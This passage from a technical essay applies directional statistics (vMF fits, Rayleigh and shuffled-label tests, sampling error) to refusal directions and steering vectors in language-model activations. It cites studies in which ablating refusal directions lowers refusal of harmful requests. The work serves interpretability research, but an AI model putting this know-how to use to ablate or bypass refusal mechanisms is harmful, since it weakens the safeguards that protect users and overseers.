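| Mistral-7B | 0.160 | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.138 | 0.156 | 0.108 | 0.107 |

The projected normal had the lowest error in five of the six models, and the mixture was slightly better in Gemma-7B. The single vMF did worse than both in all six models. In Llama-3-8B, it did slightly worse than a uniform distribution on the sphere, which has no preferred direction.

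The evidence that the projected normal outperforms the mixture is weaker than the evidence that it outperforms the single vMF. When Mudarisov and colleagues resampled the test documents, they could distinguish the projected normal's results from the mixture's only in Gemma-2B and the two Qwen models. When they measured closeness by ordinary distance, which also depends on norm, no distribution was consistently best.

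A single vMF fails because it has only one parameter for spread. Its density depends on u only through the angle between u and μ, so it spreads vectors equally in every direction around the mean. In 4,096 dimensions, if R̄ is 0.9, the angle between nearly any two vectors drawn from a vMF will be within about a degree of 36°. But two real passages about football should be closer together than a passage about football and one about tax law. Activations vary much more along some directions than others. A projected normal can reproduce this, while a mixture of vMFs approximates it with many small clusters.

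The misfit affects the mean direction less than it affects κ. As a sample grows, the normalized sum approaches the direction of the average unit vector for any distribution where that average isn't zero. So m₀ and m₁ remain sensible summaries even if neither group follows a vMF. But κ, and any probability or margin of error computed from the fitted vMF, depends on an equal spread around the mean direction, which real activations lack.

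These tests used final activations from general web text, whereas engineers usually estimate refusal directions in middle layers, from short prompts. The tests also provide little evidence about SAND, which applies the vMF to differences within pairs. Subtraction cancels much of what a pair has in common, so those differences might spread more evenly, but Nguyen and Leng didn't check this.

### What richer models would cost

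A better-fitting distribution has more parameters, and refusal datasets are small. For activations with 4,096 dimensions, the numbers to estimate are roughly:

| Distribution | Parameters |
| --- | --- |
| Single vMF | 4,096 |
| Projected normal with 16 special directions and equal spread in the rest | 70,000 |
| Mixture of 64 vMFs with a shared concentration | 262,000 |
| Projected normal with no restrictions, or Kent | 8.4 million |

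The Kent distribution is a vMF whose contours are ellipses instead of circles, so it can spread further in some directions than others. The related Bingham distribution gives a vector and its opposite the same probability, so it is unsuitable for distinguishing "toward refusal" from "away from refusal". In their work on word embeddings, Kim and colleagues rejected both because the vMF is much easier to compute with.

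A few hundred prompts are too few to fit the unrestricted models. The sample covariance from 256 prompts describes variation along at most 255 directions and shows none along the other 3,841, so any fit has to make an assumption about the spread in those directions. Mudarisov and colleagues assumed equal spread outside a limited number of directions. They chose that number by testing on held-out documents, and it ranged from 16 in Llama-3-8B to 512, the largest they tried, in Qwen2.5-7B. Their final fits used about 800 passages per model. Someone with 128 harmful prompts would have to use far fewer directions.

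Mixtures can also run out of data because they divide it among clusters. With about 800 passages and 64 clusters, each cluster has 13 passages on average, and with 128 prompts each would have two. A mixture of three or four clusters is more realistic and could separate harmful prompts by topic, but it would also give several mean directions for refusal, and the engineer would have to choose which to steer toward.

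Yu and colleagues fitted a mixture to a larger dataset of vectors from CLIP. This model represents images and captions as vectors and learns by comparing the angles between them, so a sphere suits it well. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the probability that each vector belongs to each cluster and recomputing each cluster's normalized sum with those probabilities as weights. They used the mixture to flag unfamiliar inputs. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar inputs, the share of unfamiliar inputs wrongly accepted fell from 67.8% to 48.0%. But they first whitened the vectors using a covariance matrix from about 5,000 examples, and CLIP vectors have far fewer dimensions than the activations of a 7-billion-parameter language model. A covariance matrix estimated from a few hundred prompts in 4,096 dimensions can't be inverted.

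A few odd prompts can distort an ordinary vMF fit, and robust fitting is meant to limit this distortion. In *Divergence-based Robust Generalised Bayesian Inference for Directional Data via von Mises-Fisher models*, Nakagawa, Tsuruta and colleagues (2025) developed two methods that give less weight to points the fitted distribution makes unlikely. In simulations, adding 5% or 10% of random directions increased the error of the ordinary fit but hardly affected theirs. On real wind data, the ordinary fit gave a mean direction of about 17°, while the robust fits gave 9° to 10°, closer to where most observations lay.

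Their gene-expression example is more like the high-dimensional case. The ordinary fit gave a κ of 3.3, while the robust fits gave 177 and 160. The mean directions differed much less, with about 10° between any two of the three estimates. So outliers can greatly distort κ while changing the direction only slightly, which is another reason not to rely on κ.

These methods would need careful adjustment before being used on activations. The simulations had only two, three or five dimensions and 100 to 200 points. With the setting used for the gene data, and an R̄ of 0.5 in 4,096 dimensions, a prompt 0.7° closer to the mean direction than another would get 60 times its weight. A handful of prompts would then determine the estimate. A much gentler setting would avoid this, but Nakagawa and colleagues didn't test one at that scale.

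Normalizing each activation already gives some protection against outliers. Replacing one of 128 unit vectors can move their average by at most 2/128, or about 0.016. A raw average has no such limit, so a single attention sink can distort it.

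## Testing whether a behaviour direction is real

A difference of means always produces a direction. If a researcher split 256 recipe requests at random into two lists, subtracted one list's average activation from the other's, and divided the difference by its norm, the resulting unit vector would look no different from a refusal direction.

Given a candidate refusal direction, statistics on recorded activations can show whether the examples share a direction at all, how precisely the data determine it, and whether directions from two layers or datasets really differ. They can also help establish whether one direction is enough to describe refusal. But only an experiment that edits activations can establish whether the direction causes refusal.

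### The Rayleigh test

Suppose a researcher has n pairs of prompts and turns each pair into a unit vector by normalizing the difference between its activations, as SAND does. If the pairs have nothing in common, the unit vectors point every way and mostly cancel. The Rayleigh test measures how far they fail to cancel:

R = n·p·R̄²

where p is the number of dimensions and R̄ is the mean resultant length. If every direction is equally likely, R approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom, which has mean p and standard deviation √(2p). A value far above p is evidence of a shared direction.

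The classical version needs a sample that is large compared with the number of dimensions, and refusal datasets are never that large. *On high-dimensional sign tests* (2013) removed this requirement by proving that (R − p)/√(2p) approaches a standard normal distribution as n and p both grow, whatever their relative size. *Testing uniformity on high-dimensional spheres against monotone rotationally symmetric alternatives* (Cutting, Paindaveine and Verdebout, 2015) showed that no other test that treats all directions alike has more power than this version against weak vMF alternatives.

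For n random unit vectors, R̄² averages exactly 1/n, so R̄ is about 0.1 for 100 random directions and about 0.32 for ten. This average is the same in any number of dimensions, but R̄ varies less in higher dimensions. In three dimensions, the R̄ of 100 random vectors exceeds 0.16 about 5% of the time. In 4,096 dimensions, the 5% cut-off is 0.102, and an R̄ of 0.11 would be more than nine standard deviations above average.

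A test this sensitive would detect a shared direction in almost any behaviour. With 500 pairs, random vectors give an R̄ of about 0.045, and even an R̄ of 0.1 would be about 180 standard deviations above expectation. The least steerable behaviours in Braun's data, with R̄ below 0.25, could easily pass. A significant result is therefore weak evidence that a direction will be useful for steering.

An even more sensitive test is available if the researcher fixed the direction in advance, for example from another dataset. The test statistic is the average cosine between the new unit vectors and that direction, multiplied by √(np) for n vectors in p dimensions. With 100 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, an average cosine of 0.003 is significant at the 5% level. The Rayleigh test, which covers every possible direction, needs an underlying average cosine of about 0.02.

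The test is easy to run. *Post-reduction inference for confidence sets of models* (2025) uses the high-dimensional version to check regression models and notes that standard software includes it.

### Shuffling the labels

The Rayleigh test checks whether all directions are equally likely, and activations can depart from that pattern for reasons unrelated to refusal. Raw activations do so simply because they share a large common component. If activations from unrelated prompts are typically 34.6° apart, as in the earlier example, their R̄ is about 0.91. A hundred of them would then give an R of about 339,000, compared with an expected 4,096 for random directions. Activations from cake recipes would therefore produce a significant result as easily as activations from harmful requests.

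This shared component can also make refusal harder to measure. Siu and colleagues compared activations for harmful and harmless prompts at every layer of several models and found unusually high cosine similarity between the two in Gemma-2-27B-it. They suggest this could make it very hard to extract a good refusal direction, even though the model's raw activations would fail the uniformity test by a wide margin.

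Subtracting within pairs removes the common component but leaves the anisotropy. Suppose the differences have no shared direction but spread evenly over only 50 of the 4,096 dimensions. R̄² still averages 1/n, but its standard deviation is nine times what it would be if the differences spread evenly over all 4,096. The Rayleigh test would then give a false positive about 40% of the time instead of 5%.

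Shuffled labels give a safer comparison. For paired data, a program swaps the two labels within each pair with 50% probability, which reverses the sign of that pair's difference vector, then recomputes R̄, and repeats this 999 times. If the labels carry no information, the original arrangement is as likely as any of the shuffled ones to give the highest R̄, a 1 in 1,000 chance. Reversing a vector keeps it on the same axis, so every shuffle preserves the anisotropy of the real data.

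For refusal, where the prompts usually aren't paired, the program randomly splits all the prompts into two new lists and measures the length of the difference between their mean activations. If individual activations typically lie 42 units from their average, two random lists of 128 prompts will have means about 5 units apart, so a refusal vector should be much longer than that.

The program also has to repeat any choice that used the labels. Siu and colleagues start with one candidate direction from each of the last five tokens before the reply at every layer, which makes 160 candidates in a 32-layer model. The best of 160 will look fairly good even when the labels are meaningless. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the direction on half of the prompts and testing it on the other half.

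Shuffling can't identify what the two lists differ in, so it's no substitute for matching the prompts.

### How precisely do the data determine a direction?

Suppose each unit difference has an average cosine of ρ with the true direction. It then has a component ρ along that direction and a component of about √(1 − ρ²) at right angles to it. Averaging n differences leaves the first component at ρ. The perpendicular parts are unrelated from pair to pair, so they shrink to √((1 − ρ²)/n). By Pythagoras' theorem, the cosine between the estimate and the true direction is about

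ρ / √(ρ² + (1 − ρ²)/n)

| ρ | 10 pairs | 100 pairs | 500 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.30 (72°) | 0.71 (45°) | 0.91 (24°) |
| 0.3 | 0.71 (45°) | 0.95 (18°) | 0.99 (8°) |
| 0.5 | 0.88 (29°) | 0.99 (10°) | 1.00 (4°) |

So ten pairs are rarely enough, and 100 are enough for most purposes unless the agreement is very weak. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula.

The same reasoning applies to unpaired refusal data. If the true means are 20 units apart and individual activations lie about 42 units from their own mean, the direction estimated from 128 prompts of each kind has a cosine of about 0.97 with the true direction, an error of about 15°.

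Researchers have to estimate ρ from the same data, and R̄ is too high in small samples. With a true ρ of 0.3 and ten pairs, R̄ would come out at about 0.43. Jabbar, Jiang and Popov (2026), in *Unbiased estimation of squared concentration in the Fisher-von Mises-Langevin distribution*, describe a simple correction, which estimates ρ² without bias:

(nR̄² − 1)/(n − 1)

This is the average cosine between two different vectors in the sample. For 100 vectors with an R̄ of 0.1, it is zero, the expected value for random directions. Jabbar and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimate of the vMF concentration κ exists for any sample size, which is another reason to report agreement rather than κ.

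Braun measured sampling error in Llama 2-7B-Chat by comparing directions computed from small subsets of 500 pairs with the direction computed from all 500. For most of the 36 behaviours, the cosine similarity passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. The more steerable behaviours needed fewer pairs.

Those cosines are slightly inflated because each subset was part of the 500 pairs it was compared with. Even pure noise would give a cosine of 0.45 between the average of 100 differences and the average of all 500. Adjusted for this overlap, the formula predicts cosines of 0.92 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150 when ρ is 0.2. Braun's results are therefore about what we would expect if most behaviours had a ρ of 0.2 or higher.

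### Do two directions differ?

There are two chance levels to consider when comparing directions. If two directions are unrelated and random, their cosine in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. A cosine of 0.1 would therefore be strong evidence of some relationship, even though the directions were 84° apart. (For directions estimated from activations, shuffled labels again give a better idea of chance, because anisotropy makes large cosines more common.)

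If instead two samples come from the same underlying direction, the expected cosine is less than 1 because both estimates contain noise. It is roughly

ρ² / (ρ² + (1 − ρ²)/n)

With a ρ of 0.3, the expected cosine between two independent estimates of the same direction is 0.91 for samples of 100 pairs and 0.50 for samples of ten. An angle of 60° (a cosine of 0.50) between two directions estimated from ten pairs each would therefore be no evidence that they differ.

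Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) compared directions from different prompt formats in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. With 5 to 30 examples per direction, the variation within a single format hid any differences between formats. With 200 to 500, repeated samples gave nearly identical directions, with cosines above 0.99. The comparison between formats used 250 examples per direction, so the cosines of 0.07 to 0.86 it found reflect real differences.

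Part of the explanation is where they recorded the activations. Some formats ended with an answer already filled in, while others stopped just before it, and a model performs different computations at those two points. Among formats without a filled-in answer, cosines ranged from 0.32 to 0.44. The most similar formats, which filled in the answer after an instruction, worked examples or both, had cosines of 0.61 to 0.86.

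When two estimated directions differ partly because of noise and partly because of a real difference, researchers can correct for the noise. If the refusal directions estimated from two datasets have a cosine of 0.6, and each estimate has a cosine of about 0.9 with its own underlying direction, then the underlying directions have a cosine of about 0.6/(0.9 × 0.9), or 0.74.

The residual stream carries most of an activation, including its accidental features, from one layer to the next. Neighbouring layers would therefore give similar directions for the same prompts even if the labels were random. Agreement between layers is useful evidence only to the extent that it exceeds the agreement found with shuffled labels.

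### One refusal direction or several?

Arditi and colleagues' experiments left open whether other directions also affect refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, 2025) searched for others in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, using gradient descent instead of a difference of means. They looked for vectors that made refusal steadily more likely when added in larger amounts, and whose ablation reduced refusal without changing the answers to harmless prompts.

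Ablating either the learned refusal directions or the difference of means lowered TruthfulQA scores in all seven models tested, but the loss was about 40% smaller on average with the learned directions. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the score fell from 70.8 to 63.3 with the difference of means and to 67.9 with the learned direction. On XSTest, the learned directions also produced more refusals of harmful requests for the same rate of needless refusals. The difference-of-means direction therefore seems to include some content that has little to do with refusal.

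Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of such directions. They found cones in which every direction influences refusal. Each cone consists of all combinations of several perpendicular vectors with no negative weights. A low-rank subspace also includes combinations with negative weights, so it contains the opposite of every refusal-promoting direction in it. Refusal could depend on an activation's position in such a subspace even if some directions in it don't promote refusal.

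A single refusal direction is an unlikely explanation for the cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found, because they required both addition and ablation to work. Two perpendicular vectors can each lie 45° from a single true refusal direction, and adding either one would then promote refusal. But ablating one of them would remove only half of the activation's component along the true direction. With five perpendicular vectors arranged evenly around it, ablating one would remove only a fifth.

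Two perpendicular directions may not be separate mechanisms, because removing one can change how later layers represent the other. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that intervening on one direction leave the other unaffected across layers. They found several refusal directions that met this condition.

A search over thousands of coordinates may also find a vector that makes the model refuse through a mechanism it doesn't normally use. A researcher could check for this by measuring whether activations from ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, not used in the search, differ along the learned direction. Because the direction is already fixed, this is a single comparison and needs few prompts.

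Bunin and colleagues' rotations needed 20 to 35 dimensions for their full effect on one model. This is weaker evidence about the number of refusal directions, because training may use the extra dimensions for things other than refusal.

To help test whether a single direction captures refusal, researchers could sort harmful prompts by topic, such as fraud, weapons and harassment, and compute two refusal directions for each topic from separate halves of its prompts. If the cosine similarity is 0.9 between directions for the same topic but only 0.6 between directions for different topics, one direction isn't enough. If both figures are about 0.9, a single direction describes all the topics well, though the model could still have other ways of refusing that these prompts don't reveal.

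### Does agreement predict steering success?

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) tested whether the link Braun found between agreement and steerability holds beyond Llama 2-7B-Chat. They used six newer Qwen, Gemma and Llama models and 38 datasets covering personas, truthfulness and safety. Agreement between the differences and their mean correlated with steerability at 0.63 to 0.82. The correlation was 0.65 after controlling for dataset and 0.68 after controlling for layer.

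Bhattarai and Alhanai compared agreement, a spherical measure, with a signal-to-noise ratio, which uses lengths as well as angles. The ratio is the squared length of the mean difference divided by the total variance within the two groups of activations. They call the ratio the best predictor. In their results for six individual models, it has the higher ordinary correlation in five, but agreement has a slightly higher rank correlation in all six, so neither measure is clearly better.

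They also built artificial activations from a known direction plus many overlapping ones. Agreement tended to be higher when the difference of means was closer to the known direction, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The sampling-error formula predicts this strong relationship, because a higher ρ brings the estimate closer to the true direction.

Some of the correlation with steerability may come from how the studies scaled the vectors. Both steered with multiples of the raw mean difference. When the individual differences point in similar directions, they cancel less when averaged, so the mean is longer and the same multiplier moves activations further. Braun also found that the individual differences were longer for the more steerable behaviours. A fairer test would steer every behaviour to the same concept score.

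But vector length doesn't easily explain the reliability results. Behaviours with high agreement also had fewer test prompts that moved the wrong way, and a longer vector should make each effect larger but not usually reverse it.

Agreement seems less useful for predicting how steering will affect a particular prompt. Gao and colleagues recorded how strongly they had to steer each prompt before the target concept appeared. Prompts with similar difference vectors were no more likely to need similar strengths (correlation −0.034). R̄ can help an engineer decide whether a behaviour is worth steering, but probably not how strongly to steer a given input.

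### The gate in Spherical Steering

The gate in Spherical Steering is a smooth cut-off on the concept score, not a statistical test of each activation. As explained earlier, its two vMF densities reduce to an S-shaped curve. Spherical Steering defines the gate's score as −tanh(κc), where c is the concept score, and suggests setting κ by hand, for example to 20, so the method never fits a distribution to any activations.

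That cut-off is close to what chance would produce. You and colleagues set the gate to open when its score exceeded 0.3 in their comparison on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With κ at 20, the gate opens when the concept score is below −0.015. The model's activations have 3,584 dimensions, where a random direction typically has a concept score about 0.017 above or below zero. The gate would therefore steer about 18% of activations that pointed in random directions. At a concept score of −0.05, it would already apply two thirds of its full strength.

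Real activations aren't random. They share a component that can raise or lower all their scores, so zero may not be the right dividing line either. An engineer could choose a better one from the scores of answers known to be true or false.

The gate is still useful in practice. It keeps open-ended answers usable at high strengths, and it moved the peak in Qwen's multiple-choice accuracy from strength 0.7 to 0.8. But the gated version edits fewer tokens, so it makes a smaller total change at the same setting. Comparing the gate with one that skips the same share of tokens at random would separate the effect of choosing which tokens to edit from the effect of editing fewer. A plain threshold on the concept score would be another good comparison, and would probably do about as well as the gate.

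One test of whether data follow a von Mises-Fisher (vMF) distribution, used in *The Curved Exponential Family of Cylindrical Distributions* (Aboussalah, 2026), compares how the observed directions spread around their mean with the spread that a fitted vMF predicts. Wave records from ocean buoys failed this test. For activations with 4,096 dimensions, the comparison would involve about 8.4 million quantities, so researchers would first have to reduce the activations to a few dimensions.

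### Does the direction cause the behaviour?

A direction can pass every test on recorded activations and still play no part in refusal. It might track the topic of a prompt, for instance, while refusal depends on something else. To test whether the direction affects refusal, researchers have to steer along it and compare the result with the effect of steering along other directions.

Random directions are the natural control, but the edits have to be the same size, which is difficult with ablation. Ablating a direction with a concept score of 0.3 turns an activation by 17°, while ablating a random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically turns it by less than 1°. The random direction would appear harmless mainly because ablating it hardly changed the activation.

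A better experiment would rotate each activation by the same angle, say 20°, toward the refusal direction and, separately, toward each of 99 control directions. It would use the same layer and tokens, leave out the attention sink at the start of the prompt, and keep the norm fixed. If the refusal direction were no different from the controls, it would have only a 1% chance of increasing refusals more than all 99 of them.

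Uniformly random directions are too weak as controls, because they mostly point where activations hardly vary. In Aparin and Gaintseva's experiments, turns along high-variance directions did roughly twice as much damage as turns along random ones. Some of the controls should therefore be computed from shuffled labels, which give directions that reflect the same uneven variance as the real one. Researchers should also read a sample of the answers, because a damaged model may produce text that an automatic judge mistakes for a refusal.

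Nobody appears to have published a Rayleigh test on language-model activations or a formal test of whether refusal differences follow a vMF distribution. The shuffled-label test, the comparison of topics and the matched-angle experiment also seem to be missing for refusal, though someone may have run a version of the matched-angle experiment, since interpretability researchers often use random directions as controls. All of these tests need only open models and a few hundred prompts, and those on recorded activations would take very little computing time.
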